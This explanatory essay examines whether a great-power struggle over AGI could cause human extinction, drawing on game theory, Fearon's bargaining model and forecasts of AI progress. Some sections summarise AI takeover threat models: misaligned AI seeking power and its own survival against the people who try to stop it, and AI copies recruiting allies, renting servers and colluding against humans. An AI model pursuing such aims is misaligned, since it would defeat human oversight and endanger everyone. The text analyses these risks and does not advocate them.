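# Could reaching artificial general intelligence cause human extinction through power struggles?

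## What does the argument claim, and what does it mean by AGI?

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that a power struggle over artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause human extinction. AGI here means AI that does nearly every kind of cognitive task at least as well as expert humans. A power struggle is a contest between people, companies, states or AI systems over who controls AGI or what it makes possible. The argument does not depend on the AI rebelling. People, companies and states would want AGI for themselves or fear a rival's having it, and the contest between them could escalate until no one could stop it and everyone died.

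The term AGI first appeared in a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud, according to *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into levels. Gubrud used it for systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The computer scientist Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001, and he and Ben Goertzel popularized it as a name for machines that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do.

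### AGI, superintelligence and the human yardstick

Nearly all definitions of AGI compare it with people, but they differ on which people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each domain counts for 10 per cent, and a system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old, so their scores illustrate the method but are a poor measure of current AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lower standard, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It sets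 no pass mark and instead plots where a system falls among those adults on each of ten mental faculties.

Morris and colleagues define AGI in levels. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. "Skilled" means that a system's ability in chemistry, for example, is compared only with that of people who know some chemistry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring an AGI to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as "the most competent humans". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) goes further, requiring an AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and to be able to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods.

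In chemistry, for example, these definitions require very different levels of skill. One sample question from Hendrycks and colleagues is to give the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, which a good student can work out. An Expert AGI would have to perform as well as a chemist who is better than 90% of trained chemists. The AGI of Rendall and colleagues would have to equal the best chemists alive. A government that wanted a new weapon would presumably gain a great deal from an AI at either of the two higher levels but little from one at the level of a good student, so the argument about power struggles depends on defining AGI at or near "expert" level.

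Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice. Sources draw the line between AGI and superintelligence in different places, so one may call a system AGI that another calls superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human and reserves "superintelligence" for one that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It adds that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, partly because its owner could copy it, memories included, and run the copies faster than any person thinks. The AGI in the power-struggle argument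 therefore falls between the paper's two categories.

Hendrycks and colleagues and Morris and colleagues both leave physical skills out of their definitions, so a state could have an AGI but lack the factories, robots or soldiers to act on its advice. Under any of these definitions, AI might also begin to confer power before or after it qualifies as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, notes that the "well-educated adult" test requires an AI to match such an adult across the whole range of abilities. A system with no long-term memory fails the test, even if it can break into any computer network. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for this, writing that other levels of capability, general or specific, may be enough for one actor to dominate the rest.

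### The five premises

No single author sets out the whole argument. The version below is a reconstruction from several writers, most of whom hold only parts of it.

1. Someone builds AGI.
2. AGI gives its holder a large advantage in power, or rivals believe that it does.
3. Rivals fight over it and cannot settle the matter by agreement.
4. The fighting escapes everyone's control.
5. The result kills everyone.

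The probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so the probability of the conclusion by this route is the product of the five. If each is 90 per cent, the product is about 59 per cent, and if each is 50 per cent, it is about 3 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, of how moderate doubt about each premise adds up to strong doubt about the conclusion.

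On the first premise, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, whose combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it already exists.

The second premise often appears in the literature in a stronger form, as a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which refers to advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". A supermarket that is slightly cheaper than the corner shops has an ordinary advantage, but one that can sell at a loss for years, until every other shop in town has closed, has a decisive advantage. The usual reason for expecting such a lead from AI is an *intelligence explosion*, rapid progress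 in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems do so even faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the decisive advantage for the sake of argument but later question it, because a small lead over a close competitor may not be enough.

The words "or rivals believe that it does" make the premise much easier to satisfy, since a mistaken fear can start a war just as a justified one can. But if the belief is wrong and AGI confers no great power, the two sides will fight with roughly the weapons they would have had anyway. The argument then has to show that those weapons could cause extinction.

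Two ideas from game theory and the study of war support the third premise. In a *prisoner's dilemma* each side does better by defecting, though both would be better off cooperating. Two petrol stations on the same road would both earn more if neither cut its prices, yet each gains by undercutting the other, so both cut and both earn less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out the race for AGI in the same way, with numbers whose order matters and whose size does not:

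| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to describe a view they reject. Once they count the dangers of a race, they lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. The dilemma remains after this change, because 1 is still better than 0, and their case against racing also depends on the claim that each side can influence whether the other races.

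But if both governments knew that a race between them would kill everyone, the payoff for racing together would drop below 0, and racing would no longer be the best reply to a rival who races. The third and fifth premises are therefore in tension. The more clearly a struggle leads to extinction, the less reason rivals have to enter it, unless they misjudge the danger or regard defeat as just as bad.

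A *commitment problem* arises when a bargain fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it after growing stronger. For example, suppose one of two equal partners in a small firm will inherit a fortune next year. She promises to keep sharing the profits equally, and both would prefer that to a lawsuit. But she could break the promise once she can afford to force her partner out, so he sues while they are still equals. A state in his position might start a *preventive war*, which is a war begun now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a war is particularly plausible when a state on the way to AGI cannot credibly promise not to use it for domination. AGI might also ease the problem. Rendall and colleagues observe that it could help states monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments.

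The fourth premise depends on whether any party could still end the fighting by choosing to. Suppose the first holder of AGI attempts a *pivotal act*, an action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous rival system, by wrecking every other laboratory's computers. The holder may intend a single strike to keep everyone safe, but its rivals would see an attack and might respond with whatever they had left. The danger is greater under *offence dominance*, where attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a working page from 2024 whose editors warn that it may be inaccurate, includes a similar argument that AI may be, or may produce, a technology that gives small groups extreme powers of destruction and gives nobody else a defence. The editors object that this seems to raise the chance of disaster, but not massively.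 The list also includes the argument that AI may intensify competition, which can produce outcomes that every competitor dislikes.

These writers give the fifth premise the least support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes preventive war and nuclear instability more likely, but the harm they describe is catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. Rendall and colleagues write about extinction, but they expect it from superintelligence that escapes human control, and they treat war as a separate danger of the race. Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment, asks instead what happens when many people each control an AGI.

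### Why obedient AI is enough

The better-known argument that AI could cause human extinction concerns *misaligned AI*, which pursues goals its makers and owners did not intend. In rough outline, developers train a very capable system without knowing exactly what goals it has acquired. The system seeks power, resources and its own survival because these would help it achieve almost any goal. It is more capable than the people who try to stop it, so it succeeds, and people lose control of their future and perhaps their lives. Better engineering could in principle prevent this at the outset by giving the system the goals its makers wanted.

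The power-struggle argument still applies if AI is *intent-aligned*, meaning that it does what its owner wants, whether or not the owner means well. If two hostile governments each had such an AI, both would be better able to pursue their aims, but their reasons for hostility would remain. Relatedly, Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

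Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks. Misaligned AGI could take over. Someone could use aligned AGI to dominate the world. States could start a preventive war to keep a rival from getting AGI. A series of AI-driven disruptions could weaken societies until they collapse. Or people could gradually hand over power to AI systems because those who refuse would fall behind their competitors. Alignment by itself removes only the first risk, though they grant that reliable AI might help with the others. They also suggest that some of these risks may become more probable as others become less so. For example, if we learn that a takeover by misaligned AGI is unrealistic, misuse by people may be more probable, since an AI that reliably obeys is a more dependable weapon.

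Morris and colleagues give some reason to doubt that expert-level AI is enough to create the danger. They expect most concerns about existential risk to emerge at their two top levels, "Exceptional" AGI and superintelligence, and they associate the "Expert" level with economic disruption and lost jobs. Their example of a nation that might gain a large military advantage is the first to reach superintelligence. The paper is about definitions and makes these judgements briefly, with little argument, but they show that placing the danger at expert level is contested.

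### Extinction and lesser disasters

Extinction is the death of every human being. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A world dictatorship that never ended could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. A nuclear war that killed billions of people might not be one if the survivors rebuilt.

Writers on AI risk often don't distinguish clearly between these outcomes. The AI Impacts list opens by grouping arguments that AI could cause extinction with arguments that it could "drastically limit human influence over the long-run future". Morris and colleagues use "x-risk" for existential "or other very extreme risks". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more exact, but their threshold is well short of extinction. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people, about one person in eighty,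 or do something comparably bad.

The distinction affects how much a piece of evidence proves. AI Impacts has an entry on people who agree about most things today but would want very different worlds if they had far more power. A utilitarian and a Christian may both work against poverty now, yet each might regard the other's ideal future as a terrible loss. Such differences are a good reason to expect a bitter struggle over AGI, and a reason to fear that the winner will impose something lasting on everyone else. But the loser may well survive, so an argument for extinction must include a reason why both the loser and the winner would die.

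## Would AI at the level of human experts really shift power?

The United States and China already employ huge numbers of experts, and one more would not change the balance between them. If AGI is only as good as an expert, the second premise needs a reason why owning it would be worth more than hiring one. The usual reason is that AI is software. Its owner can copy it, run it day and night, and put the copies to work on building better AI.

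### Counting the copies

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this argument in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. Earlier writers had mostly worried about superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argued that "merely human-level" AI could also defeat humanity, by coming to rival humans in numbers and resources. He had in mind AI that could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer.

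Training such a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run many copies. Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. On those assumptions, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or about 300 million copies for one year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and over a hundred times the US armed forces, including reserves.

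The number of copies depends heavily on two guesses, how much computation each copy needs and how large the training run is. If a copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it uses about 3.2 × 10²² in a year, and Karnofsky's estimate falls from 300 million copies to 32 million. If the training run also takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times fewer than he assumed, the developer can run only about 16,000 copies.

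| Operations used in training | Copies for a year, at 10¹⁴ operations a second each | Copies for a year, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | about 160,000 | about 16,000 |
| 10³⁰ | about 320 million | about 32 million |

A government with 320 million extra experts would have more workers than almost any country. With 16,000, it would have roughly the staff of a large university, which would be valuable but would hardly overturn the balance of power through numbers alone.

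The smaller figure understates the work that the copies could do. If training took only three months, the same computers could do four times as much in a full year, enough to run 64,000 copies instead of 16,000. Copies that never stopped would also work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee, so even 16,000 of them would put in the hours of about 70,000 people. But copies of one system share its blind spots, so they might all get stuck at the same step of a hard problem, while 16,000 different people would try many approaches.

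Karnofsky was writing about AI systems that turn on people, and his argument changes in two ways if they obey their owners instead. He answers the objection that AI without a body can do little harm by saying that AI systems could recruit human allies, earn money and rent servers until they had a secure base. A government's obedient AI would not need to do this, because the government already has soldiers, factories and police. He answers the objection that AI systems held by many companies and states will balance each other by saying that this doesn't help if the systems all side with one another against humans. That reply fails when each AI serves its owner. If one state has 16,000 copies and its rival has 12,000, neither is in a position to dominate, and the outcome depends largely on who has more chips and better AI.

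### AI that does AI research

An owner with thousands of copies of an expert-level AI could set them to work on AI research. Most writers who expect superintelligence soon after AGI expect it to happen in roughly this way. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that the explosion may not follow. Each discovery may make AI a better researcher, but it also leaves one fewer easy discovery to make. In industries from farming to semiconductors, keeping up a steady rate of progress has taken more and more research effort. The authors, most of whom are economists, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up by itself, even if nobody added researchers or chips. In their model this happens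 when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which is how fast the methods for training AI become more efficient, divided by how fast research effort grows;
- the gain in AI capability from more efficient methods;
- the gain in research effort from more capable AI.

They set the first quantity at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the second at about 6.5, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. The third is the hardest to measure, but it must be more than about 0.15 (1 ÷ 6.5) for the product to exceed 1. Each extra point on the index would then have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

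The actual gain seems to be smaller. When the AI company Anthropic released its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model in February 2025, studies disagreed about whether AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by April 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, while 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

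Better data could easily change this result. The authors think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop's strength below 9 per cent. But the tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate, and they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year. Using the newer estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, so the loop would already be strong enough. However, research effort has probably also grown faster since 2024, which would raise the threshold again. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

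Other figures from the companies show AI doing more of the work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared the decisions of its AI and its human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These are the companies' own figures about their own products, and more code does not always mean more discoveries. The same systems also do badly on complex debugging. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. It adds that such AI is not inevitable, but could come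 sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Even an acceleration that sustained itself for a while might soon stop. Suppose training an AI involves two jobs that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that job's computing needs to nothing, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and they note that a shortage of chips for experiments could also end one. Politics could end one too. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, because adding computing power and AI agents to a problem brings more waste and repetition. He still expects changes in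 the next few years that will destabilise societies.

Forecasts vary widely. In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better methods, would become three times as fast by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

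Faster progress would matter for power because it would widen the gap between the leader and everyone else. If progress became ten times as fast, a laboratory six months behind its rival would be as far behind as if it trailed by five years at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could in this way become large differences in power between firms or states. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the specialists who responded saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

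### Slow adoption and the limits of intelligence

An AI that performs well in a laboratory may take a long time to change anything outside it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is the main reason not to expect AGI to bring a sudden upheaval. Their May 2025 newsletter essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, argues that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), with which both men are affiliated, they think the effects of AI will depend on how it spreads through society over the long term. They compare AI to electricity, and Kapoor said in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that its impact would unfold gradually over decades.

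Many factory owners who bought the first electric motors used them to turn the same shafts and belts that steam engines had turned, and saved little. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Businesses may be at a similar stage with AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three.

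But a state could gain power from AI long before most of its economy had adopted it. An intelligence agency can use AI to break into foreign networks without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. AI companies can also adopt their own products very quickly, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests. Cunningham and colleagues think that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in "narrow" capabilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and the AI can try again at once. Breaking into a computer is largely a task of this kind, whereas equipping an army also requires people to build weapons, train soldiers and find out whether new tactics work. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that AGI would quickly bring general military superiority, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could bring a sudden advantage in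 cyberattacks.

Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, raises a different doubt in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that people dominate other animals partly because they cooperate and inherit knowledge and tools, not just because each person is cleverer than each chimpanzee. A brilliant engineer alone in a forest could not build a telephone. Similarly, an AI that matched or surpassed her intelligence would not automatically have the power of the society that trained her.

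This is a strong objection to the idea that a clever AI could take over starting with no resources, but it has less force when the AI works for a government. The government has laboratories, money, records and the authority to give orders, and it can let its AI use them. Grace's point still weakens any argument based only on the number of copies. If a country has plenty of weapons designers but too few factories, another 16,000 designers will not help it much.

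### A lead that rivals can close

Even if AGI does bring real power, the first to build it might still fail to dominate the others, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons. They think it plausible that no single step in AI capability would let an AI's owner dominate anyone one step behind. If the levels of capability were numbered, a state at level 30 might dominate a state at level 15, but not one at level 29. People who favour a race seem to believe that some step would be decisive in this way. If none is, the outcome depends on how far ahead the leader can get and how long it can stay there.

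Followers have some advantages. If each improvement at the frontier costs more than the one before, catching up is cheaper than leading. A follower can also train its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives to paying customers, a technique called distillation, or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would keep out a well-resourced state that made the theft a top priority. Observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a company could not reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of hasty repairs. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage could make any leader's advantage short-lived.

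But a country that steals a model still needs computers to run it. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many copies, though each would be as capable as the leader's on the day of the theft. A stolen model also goes out of date. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a model stolen three months ago would be behind by two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and the spies would have to keep stealing newer models. Theft is therefore a serious obstacle to lasting dominance if progress is steady, but a smaller one during an intelligence explosion.

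Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even such an explosion might not let the leader dominate others. The leader would have to keep control of its own AI, which is harder when each new system arrives before anyone has properly examined the last. If it lost control, no state would have the advantage. They add that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics could prevent even a very advanced AI from producing them quickly. Rivals might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. A state with far better AI would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons, unless AI could neutralise them.

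Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider any of these points conclusive. For example, AI might help companies secure their models against theft. But together, these obstacles make it doubtful that expert-level AI would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. That would probably require a large lead in superintelligence or something close to it. The second premise requires only a large advantage, which is easier to believe. A state that could read its rivals' secrets and disable their networks, even for only a few months, would have a large advantage and might feel pressure to use it before the others caught up.

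### Danger before AGI, and AGI without the danger

The trouble might start before AGI, although the argument so far assumes otherwise. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger are concerned with "prepotent" AI, which would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop once it was deployed. It would not have to be generally intelligent. An AI that could multiply very fast, or influence people very skilfully, might be prepotent even if it was bad at most other things.

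A power struggle could start before AGI for a similar reason, since governments would badly want an AI that could break into almost any network. If a struggle began over such a system, the argument would not need its first premise, and its second would have to specify which abilities matter instead of relying on general ones. The prospect of millions of copies doing every kind of expert work would no longer be enough to support the argument.

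Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers think AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued this in *Noema* in 2023, as did Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues in a 2026 *Nature* piece titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". If these writers are right, the world has had AGI for some time, possibly three years, and no state has used it to dominate the others or gone to war to stop a rival from having it.

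Someone who believes in the power-struggle argument could explain this in several ways. The AI may match ordinary people but not experts. It may be good enough, but no one has a lead worth fighting over because several companies have built similar AI and many people can use it. Or the effects may take longer to appear. All three are reasonable, but each weakens the argument somewhat. The first two imply that AGI is dangerous only if it reaches expert level and one side is well ahead. Anyone who offers the third concedes a good deal to Narayanan and Kapoor.

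The argument may also become impossible to test if its defenders respond to every peaceful year by raising the standard for AGI. A fairer test would be a period of a year or more in which one state or company had expert-level AI and nobody else was close, which does not seem to have happened yet. The peace so far is therefore good evidence that human-level AI does not set off a struggle merely by existing, but it is not much evidence of what would happen if one side had a long lead.

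### Believing in the advantage

Rivals might also fight over an advantage that does not exist, and some influential people already talk as if the advantage were certain. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In a 2024 essay that was reportedly widely read in Washington, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage".

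Such beliefs are hard to check. An analyst can count the planes on an airfield from a satellite photograph, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show how good the AI inside is. Rendall and colleagues observe that even direct tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. They might then go to war, both expecting to win. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis.

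Leaders can also underestimate AI. Rendall and colleagues think that many will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it, and that this makes preventive war less likely. The danger of war would be greatest if leaders suddenly stopped dismissing it, perhaps because a company abroad announced that its AI had begun to improve itself. The company might be mistaken, or exaggerating to attract investors, but foreign governments might act before anyone could show that the claim was false.

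## Could the race for AGI start a war between great powers?

Governments that want AGI, or fear a rival having it, still have a good reason not to fight over it, because a war would hurt both sides. They could instead share the technology, split its profits or trade it for something else. The third premise therefore needs an explanation of why they would fail to reach a deal. Several writers on AI take their explanation from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon.

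### Why rivals fail to make a deal

Fearon imagines two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), and both do better with any split that leaves each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability *p*, and the war would cost them *a* and *b* respectively, measured as shares of what they dispute. Both then prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Since war always costs something, this range always exists. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning has no need to fight, because it can demand about 80 per cent in negotiations.

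This result assumes that the two sides can divide what they dispute. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can nearly always add money, land or concessions on another issue to a deal. Only one country can build AGI first, but the leader in AI could similarly give the follower access to its systems or a share of the income.

Fearon thinks rational states mostly fail to agree for one of two reasons. The first is private information. If each party in his example feels certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. The two could share what they know before fighting, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust what the other says. An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, gives the example of the Soviet Union, which purportedly flew the same fighter planes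 over a parade more than once to make its air force look larger.

AI makes such bluffs easier, because outsiders have trouble judging how good a rival's AI is. The essay predicts this will get harder once companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, though a well-placed spy would make it easier. States also have reasons to hide real strength, because a secret way into a rival's network, unlike a tank, may be worthless once it has been shown off. If an AI found a flaw in a rival's missile-warning network, for example, its owner could prove this by revealing the flaw, but the rival would then repair it.

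The second reason, the commitment problem, can cause a war even when each side knows everything about the other. No court can hold a rising state to its promises, so its rival may prefer to fight now. According to Fearon, the rival may fear "the peace it will have to accept" once the other state is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. For example, Iraq was never going to invade the United States after seizing Kuwait in 1990, but it might have gained enough control over oil to dictate terms. Fearon also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

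AGI could shift power further and faster than oil. The LessWrong essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. Other countries could then do little to punish it for breaking its promises. That estimate is one writer's judgement, and it is about superintelligence. A country with expert-level AGI would probably still need allies and trade, so the threat of losing them would give it some reason to keep its promises.

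### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a commitment problem can lead to war and what can prevent it. The example simplifies Fearon's model, which has no final period and gives future gains less weight than present ones.

States A and B share a benefit worth 1 in each of ten periods, and A is about to build AGI. If they fight now, the winner takes the whole benefit for all ten periods. B has a 0.5 chance of winning, so war is worth 5 to B on average, minus whatever B loses by fighting. If B waits, A gets AGI, and B's chance of winning a later war falls to 0.05.

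To keep the peace, A can give B the entire benefit in the first period, which is worth 1. After that, A has no reason to give B more than the 0.05 a period that B could expect to win by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 to B, and B does better by attacking if it would lose less than 3.55 from the war itself. Both would prefer an equal split in every period to a war, but B knows in advance that A would have a strong reason to stop sharing equally once it had AGI.

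B may also doubt that AGI will change much. If B thinks the shift is only 20 per cent likely, and otherwise expects to keep receiving 0.5 a period, it expects an average of 0.41 in each later period. Peace is then worth 1 + 9 × 0.41 = 4.69 to B, so B gains from war only if its losses from fighting are less than 0.31.

| How likely B thinks the shift is | The most that peace is worth to B | War pays if it costs B less than |
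|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.45 | 3.55 |
| 60% | 3.07 | 1.93 |
| 20% | 4.69 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 5.10 | war never pays |

Disbelief therefore works strongly against war. Below about 12 per cent, B would choose peace even if fighting cost it nothing.

Nuclear weapons deter war by making it more destructive. The whole benefit over ten periods is worth only 10, and a war that destroyed B's largest cities might well bring a greater loss than that. No belief about AGI would then make the war worthwhile. But B's leaders might hope to keep the war small. Suppose B's loss would be 1 in a limited war and 50 in a nuclear war. If its leaders see a 10 per cent chance that the war becomes nuclear, the expected loss is 5.9, and even leaders who are certain of B's decline will hold back. If they see a 5 per cent chance, the expected loss is 3.45, and leaders who are certain of decline will attack. A small error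 in estimating the risk of escalation could therefore decide whether B attacks, but only if its leaders are already nearly certain that AGI will ruin them.

Whether leaders choose war also depends on what they think they would lose by avoiding it. A ruler who expects a rival's AGI to end his regime may accept a war that would seem insane if he expected to lose only trade.

### Would either government attack?

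Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, points out that a state with a motive for war will attack only if it also concludes that force is a good way to get what it wants. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race. The attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power stations or researchers, using anything from missiles to hacking and assassination.

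According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The essay adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. B's even chance of winning in the worked example therefore seems too high. If it were 0.2, war would be worth 2 before costs, and even if B were certain to decline, war would be justified only if it cost less than 0.55. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient, which would lower an attacker's chances further.

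Rendall and colleagues list preventive war among the dangers of a race, but they have doubts about it. They think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed state over something that looks as harmless as writing software. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very fast.

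China might not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests China could let American companies do the expensive work, then copy the results and put them to use faster. In that case, it would want to spy on American laboratories and would have little reason to bomb them. Its leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that a private company had built.

A small attack is a more plausible start to a conflict than a sudden missile strike on hundreds of buildings. Mueller notes that a low chance of success does little to deter an attack that costs almost nothing to try. A government might damage a data centre's cooling system or have a researcher killed if it thought its rival could not prove who was responsible. The rival might guess correctly and retaliate, and the two governments could move towards a war neither had planned. The conflict would still have to grow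 a great deal before it became a war between great powers.

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. It would take much less for the race to worsen this old dispute than to give two peaceful states a reason to fight. Mueller observes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry, even if AI had little to do with why the war began.

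In all these cases, much depends on what leaders believe. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. Jack Clark of Anthropic, in his newsletter Import AI, summed up the answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He adds that someone who convinces a government that AGI will transform the world may help it prepare, but may also give it a reason to attack. AI companies are already making that argument. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, states flatly that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations.

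### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

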